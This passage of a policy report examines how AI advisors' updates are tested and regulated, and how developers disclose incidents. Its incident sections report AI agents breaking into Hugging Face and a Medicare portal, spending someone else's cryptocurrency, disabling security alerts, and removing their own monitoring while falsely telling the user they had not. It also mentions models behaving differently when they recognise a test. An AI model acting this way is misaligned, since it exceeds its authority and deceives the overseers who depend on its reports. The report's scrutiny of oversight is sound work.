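The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. If both versions answer the same cases and mostly make the same mistakes, the developer needs fewer cases. For example, if the new version corrects a harmful answer in 0.1% of cases and introduces one in 0.6%, about 2,200 cases would be enough, because the mistakes the versions share cancel out.

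The developer should also decide in advance how large an increase in harmful answers would be acceptable. Without this margin, a test too small to detect an increase looks like a success. If the margin is 0.5 percentage points, the new version should pass only when the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase is below that margin. If the old and new versions are equally safe, each would need to be tested on about 6,200 cases for the new one to have an 80% chance of passing.

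An overall pass can still hide a dangerous change. In this invented example, both versions answer the same 8,000 cases.

| Type of case | Cases | Harmful answers, old version | Harmful answers, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners | 800 | 8 (1.0%) | 40 (5.0%) |
| Everything else | 7,200 | 72 (1.0%) | 40 (0.6%) |
| Total | 8,000 | 80 (1.0%) | 80 (1.0%) |

The new version is five times as likely as the old one to give harmful advice about blood thinners. It still passes, because the total has not changed and the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to +0.3 points.

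Real updates can produce the same pattern. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight model releases by how often attempts to provoke harmful answers succeeded. Between generations of GPT models, success fell by 4% for text-only attempts but rose by 18% for those that also used images. A single overall score would have missed this change, as it would have in Kaplan's experiment.

Checking each type of case separately makes false alarms more likely. If a developer checks 20 types, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Using fresh cases to retest the types that fail would clear up most of these. In small categories, a test can also miss a real increase in risk. Even if the two versions were equally safe on blood thinners, 800 cases would be too few to rule out an increase of half a point. Dangerous topics therefore need more test cases than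 their share of ordinary use would suggest.

### Why software can take this test and a doctor cannot

A computer can produce 15,400 answers, 7,700 from each version, in hours. Grading them at two minutes each would take one doctor about 13 working weeks. Another AI model could do most of the grading while doctors checked a sample. Kaplan argues that the grader's biases should largely cancel out if it treats both versions alike, unless the change affects only things the grader can't detect.

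A doctor who saw 30 patients a day, 220 days a year, would need 14 months to see 7,700 patients. By then the doctor's skills might have changed again. Nobody could go back and test the doctor's earlier skills on the same patients, and a doctor who reviewed the same written cases twice would remember some of them. A developer that keeps the old version of an AI advisor can compare it with the new one and roll back to it.

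Software is easy to test because every copy of a version is the same, but this also makes a faulty update dangerous. ChatGPT runs on servers that OpenAI controls, so when the company replaces a model, everyone who uses that model gets the new advice. If a service answers a million health questions a day and its rate of harmful answers rises from 1% to 1.5%, it would give 5,000 more harmful answers every day. A doctor who sees 30 patients a day, with the same decline, would give about one more harmful answer every seven working days.

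A developer can limit the damage by releasing an update to 1% of users first. On its first day, the new version would answer 10,000 questions, enough to compare it with the old version, and would give about 50 more harmful answers than the old version would have. OpenAI also tested its April update on a small group, but learned mainly that those users liked it. A gradual release protects people only if somebody grades the answers for harm before more users get the update.

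### Changes the FDA approves in advance

The maker of an authorised medical device in the United States must normally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the maker can instead include a predetermined change control plan in an application. If the FDA authorises the plan, later changes that follow it need no new application. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

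- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing the changes
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how they affect one another.

Under the FDA's 2024 edition, the manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and compares each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. If every monthly update only had to stay within half a percentage point of the one before, the rate of harmful answers could climb from 1% to 7% in a year without any update failing a check. If a change misses its pass mark and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, the manufacturer must record the failure and abandon the change.

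In a January 2025 webinar, the FDA gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers and works with a particular drug. The manufacturer's plan allowed changes to speed up detection as long as accuracy stayed above a set level. The manufacturer retrained the software, which then processed images 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, and did not need to submit a new application. It would have to submit one before distributing a version for a different dose of the drug, because the plan did not include that change.

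A plan must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. FDA staff stressed at the webinar that plans are optional. A manufacturer without one can still submit an application for each significant change.

OpenAI's April update would have been hard to fit into such a plan because it combined several changes meant to improve the model in general, and its worst effect was unplanned. A deployer that rents its model would also struggle to write a plan, since it cannot describe changes that the developer has not yet decided to make. It could promise to test every new model before switching, but only if the developer let it keep using the old one in the meantime.

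### Substantial modification in the European Union

The UK's National Commission has called for managed change too, but the European Union already has a legal test. Its AI Act places the strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices and AI for certain listed uses, such as recruitment. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements.

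The Act, as published by the European Commission, defines a substantial modification as a later change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start are not substantial modifications, much as under an FDA plan.

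CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis by a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, shows how uncertain the boundary is. In one example, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it, so providers have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. The FDA guards against this better by preferring specific changes that a manufacturer can verify.

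Another of CERRE's examples involves a hospital with several connected AI systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The risk system's vendor releases a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then work less well, even though nobody has changed it, because its makers tested it with the old estimates. In that case the update has caused drift in the alarm system, and neither product has undergone a substantial modification.

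### Whether these rules reach a general chatbot

An FDA plan exists only as part of a device's authorisation, so a general chatbot that has never been authorised cannot have one. The EU test has a similar gap because, as CERRE points out, general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment against which to judge a change. But a company that turns such a system into a high-risk product becomes responsible for assessing it, even though the model's developer may later change the model inside it.

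The European Commission's draft guidelines, which are not binding, could extend the rules further. They would judge a system's intended use partly from promotional and technical documents, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). A general-purpose system could count as high-risk if its developer does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. Legal advice would probably still fall outside the rules, because the Act's list covers AI that helps courts interpret the law but not AI that advises the public.

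The European Union has also delayed the high-risk rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by those dates will mostly come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives developers a reason to launch early and to describe later updates as minor, which is what OpenAI had expected its April 2025 update to be.

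## Failures that tests do not show, and who is told about them

A new version of an AI advisor can match the old one on thousands of test cases and still fail its users. Users may leave out facts that the test cases supplied, and they then have to interpret the answer on their own. The developer does not see any harm that follows, so regulators also depend on someone noticing and reporting it.

### The same chatbots with and without people

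In late 2024 Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised study with 1,298 British adults, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios; in one, a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

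Participants imagined they were the patient, chose what to do and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three chatbots or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models. The table compares those results with what the same models mentioned in conversation with participants.

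| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Chose the right action, working alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Using a chatbot made participants worse at identifying relevant conditions. They named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, compared with a little under half in the control group, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, including whether to get help. About 43% of these responses were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

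Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 69% when they relied on what a participant told them. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

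The larger drop, from 69% to less than 35%, came after the chatbot had shown participants the right condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

Some answers were also wrong. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

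Ordinary tests would not have revealed these problems. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how well people did in it. An examiner who used simulated patients to save money could therefore approve an advisor that confuses real patients.

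The three models are now well out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests, but think it unclear whether their users will do any better. Participants were also acting, for £2.25, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully or follow advice more closely. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied real ChatGPT conversations, some with much newer models, but they graded what the chatbot wrote, not what people did next, so their study cannot show whether the gap that Bean and colleagues measured has narrowed.

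A deployer could afford to find out by repeating such a trial for every major model update, since payments to participants in the main study came to about £2,900. With 600 responses for each version, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about eight percentage points in the share of people who choose the right action. A trial of that size is large enough to catch a new style of answer that confuses many users, but far too small to catch a rare and dangerous mistake.

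Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) by the evaluation company Apollo Research, which cites its earlier work with OpenAI. Unannounced checks may help, but faults that nobody thought to test for are found only in use, if they are found at all.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then searched its older records and set up a public page listing other cases in which its models had done things nobody had authorised. The cases mostly come from training, testing and internal work, and none involves advice to a patient or client, but they are the best available evidence of how long a developer can take to discover what its systems have done and tell others.

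*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 incidents by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and months passed before OpenAI noticed them or made them public. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and a second AI model that graded the work did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. In another, on 26 June, a model spent someone else's cryptocurrency to complete a task, and OpenAI did not find out until September.

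OpenAI found two later cases much sooner. On 3 October an agent switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. On 6 October the company discovered that another agent, which was moving a program to a new system, had removed the program's safety monitoring and then told the user that it had not. OpenAI described both cases publicly on 20 October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company thinks the agents may have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

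The false denial matters for AI advisors because the monitoring of doctors and solicitors relies partly on what they declare about themselves. A doctor who lies risks a finding of dishonesty, which can end a career, but an AI advisor risks nothing comparable. To find out what its advisor did, a deployer should therefore check the system's records rather than ask it.

The case with the widest consequences began on 19 June, Australian time, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs the scheme, that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. The dates in the table come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare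 breach* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
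| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute know | 92 |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The government set up a taskforce and now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, a blog post summarising the company's statement).

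The delay had two main parts, and a reporting deadline would have shortened only the second. For up to 54 days OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. A deadline could not have started until somebody knew, so only better monitoring of its agents could have shortened this part. OpenAI then knew for at least another 29 days before it told the agency. If it had been obliged to report within 15 days of recording the incident, the email would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour limit would have brought it forward to 15 August.

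The email also went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Hospitals, by contrast, know where to report a doctor, although nearly half had gone 17 years without doing so.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a procedure that OpenAI adopted in September for future cases. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and employees who are overruled can take the matter to senior leaders. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer and have no deadline, though OpenAI may issue an initial notice.

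This assigns the slowest track to the cases where speed matters most, because a third party such as Services Australia may need to protect itself. There can be good reasons to delay publication, such as giving the victim time to repair a weakness before others learn of it, but the victim should still be told privately at once. The procedure is also voluntary, and OpenAI can change it.

### What the law requires developers to report

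Three sets of laws require, or will soon require, some developers to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so that fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

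Both deadlines are shorter than the 30 days that American hospitals have to report that they have restricted a doctor, but they apply to a much narrower class of events. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also covers some injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. The death of one patient after a chatbot recommended a fatal dose would fit neither category.

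Deception by a model can count too, but only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The agent that falsely denied removing its monitoring would qualify only if OpenAI or a regulator thought its deception showed such a risk. The Medicare breach injured nobody and would probably not have qualified either.

Legislators set these thresholds in laws meant to prevent disasters, and companies wrote their own safety policies for the same purpose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A regulator that received a report of every bad answer would struggle to find the reports that warned of a disaster. But an AI advisor is much more likely to harm people one at a time, and a thousand people could die in separate cases that each fall below the threshold.

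The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. A "serious incident" includes the death of a single person or serious harm to someone's health, if an AI system caused it directly or indirectly. Providers of high-risk systems must report such incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or within ten if someone has died. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay".

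The table applies these rules to two examples. In one, a patient dies after following an AI advisor's dosing advice. In the other, a client loses a home after an AI advisor gives the wrong court deadline. The table also includes Utah's terms for trials like Nolla Health's, which bind a company by agreement rather than by a general law.

| Rule | Deadline | Patient's death | Client's lost home |
|---|---|---|---|
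| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 after a death | Covered if the product is high-risk, though medical devices report mostly under device law | Probably not covered, since legal advice to the public is not on the high-risk list |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Covered if the model led to the death | Covered only if the loss counts as serious harm to property |
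| Utah's terms for AI prescribing trials | 24 hours | Covered | Outside the scheme |

Even the European rules leave gaps. The requirements for high-risk medical devices do not apply until August 2028. OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but an incident in which its agents filled a German wiki did not clearly fit either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The article also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks.

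A developer may never hear about a death that followed its chatbot's advice. Suppose a man describes a sudden headache to a chatbot, lies down in a dark room as it suggests, and dies of a brain bleed. His family may not know that he asked it anything. The doctor who certifies the death has no reason to look at his phone, and the developer sees a conversation that ended normally. A neighbouring doctor noticed how many of Harold Shipman's patients were dying, but nobody can compare death rates among the users of different chatbots.

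Reports that reach a regulator may not be shared with others who use the same model. Under California's law, reports go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries. A hospital using a model with a reported fault might therefore not learn of it, much as a hospital hiring Christopher Duntsch would have learned nothing from the National Practitioner Data Bank. Some secrecy encourages companies to report candidly, but the office could still warn other deployers about the fault.

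### Assessors who work inside the companies

Incident reports depend on what a company notices and admits. An outside assessor with access to the company's records could check whether it had missed or withheld any incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

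On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They may publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The table gives the terms of three of the agreements.

| Assessor and company | Access | What it may publish | What the company controls |
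|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Its own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto | Narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Public reports, including an explanation of the limits on its work | Redactions, requests for delay, and which employees have approval to talk freely |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and past records | A report on released models, including what access OpenAI refused | Redactions, approval of Transluce's staff, and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models |

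In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Employees can point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

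In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary decision to let credible assessors do valuable work, but concludes that the scheme falls short of Altman's promise.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal model, it could tell the company and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive an unredacted report, but it could not tell Services Australia or the public.

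The assessors have tried to protect their independence in other ways. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will say publicly whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four companies covered approved which confidential facts METR could publish, and METR likewise stated whether the omissions mattered, so readers at least know when something important is missing.

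An organisation can also depend on a company for access to unreleased models, and if its work requires that access, it has a lot to lose if the company shuts it out. Transluce hopes to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but the two sides have not settled the details, so it will write its first report while negotiating for the second. Readers cannot rule out that this will make the first report gentler, though it need not. METR is in a stronger position, because it works with several companies and could survive losing one.

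Some evidence suggests that evaluators who are given access to a company still report on it publicly. In November, weeks after Anthropic announced METR's new access, METR published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its development of new models. According to NPR, the report caused concern in the field and led to calls for regulation.

Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners leaves out that examiners get their power from working for the government, and that a bank cannot choose them or send them away. The General Medical Council can also obtain documents without a hospital's consent. METR and the other assessors need an invitation. For now that is better than nothing, since no American law gives anyone a right to enter, and the assessors may learn enough to help legislators write such a law.

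The assessors are also looking for particular dangers. Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine the safeguards on them, and Transluce is studying whether OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation. Neither has set out to check whether ChatGPT's users understand its medical advice, or whether its legal advice misses deadlines. An assessor could check both with the same kind of access, if asked, and if the company agreed to share real conversations with enough protection for users' privacy.

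Illinois will be the first state to require outside scrutiny. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer will not be able to stop the audits after an unfavourable one. But if it can choose and pay its auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, it may prefer a less thorough one.

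A yearly audit could at least show whether a developer reports what it knows. An auditor could read a random sample of the developer's internal incident records and compare the date on each with the date anyone outside learned of the incident. In the Medicare case, this would have revealed a gap of at least 29 days. The auditor would also have had to examine the agent's original logs to discover the 54 days before OpenAI's staff recorded the breach.
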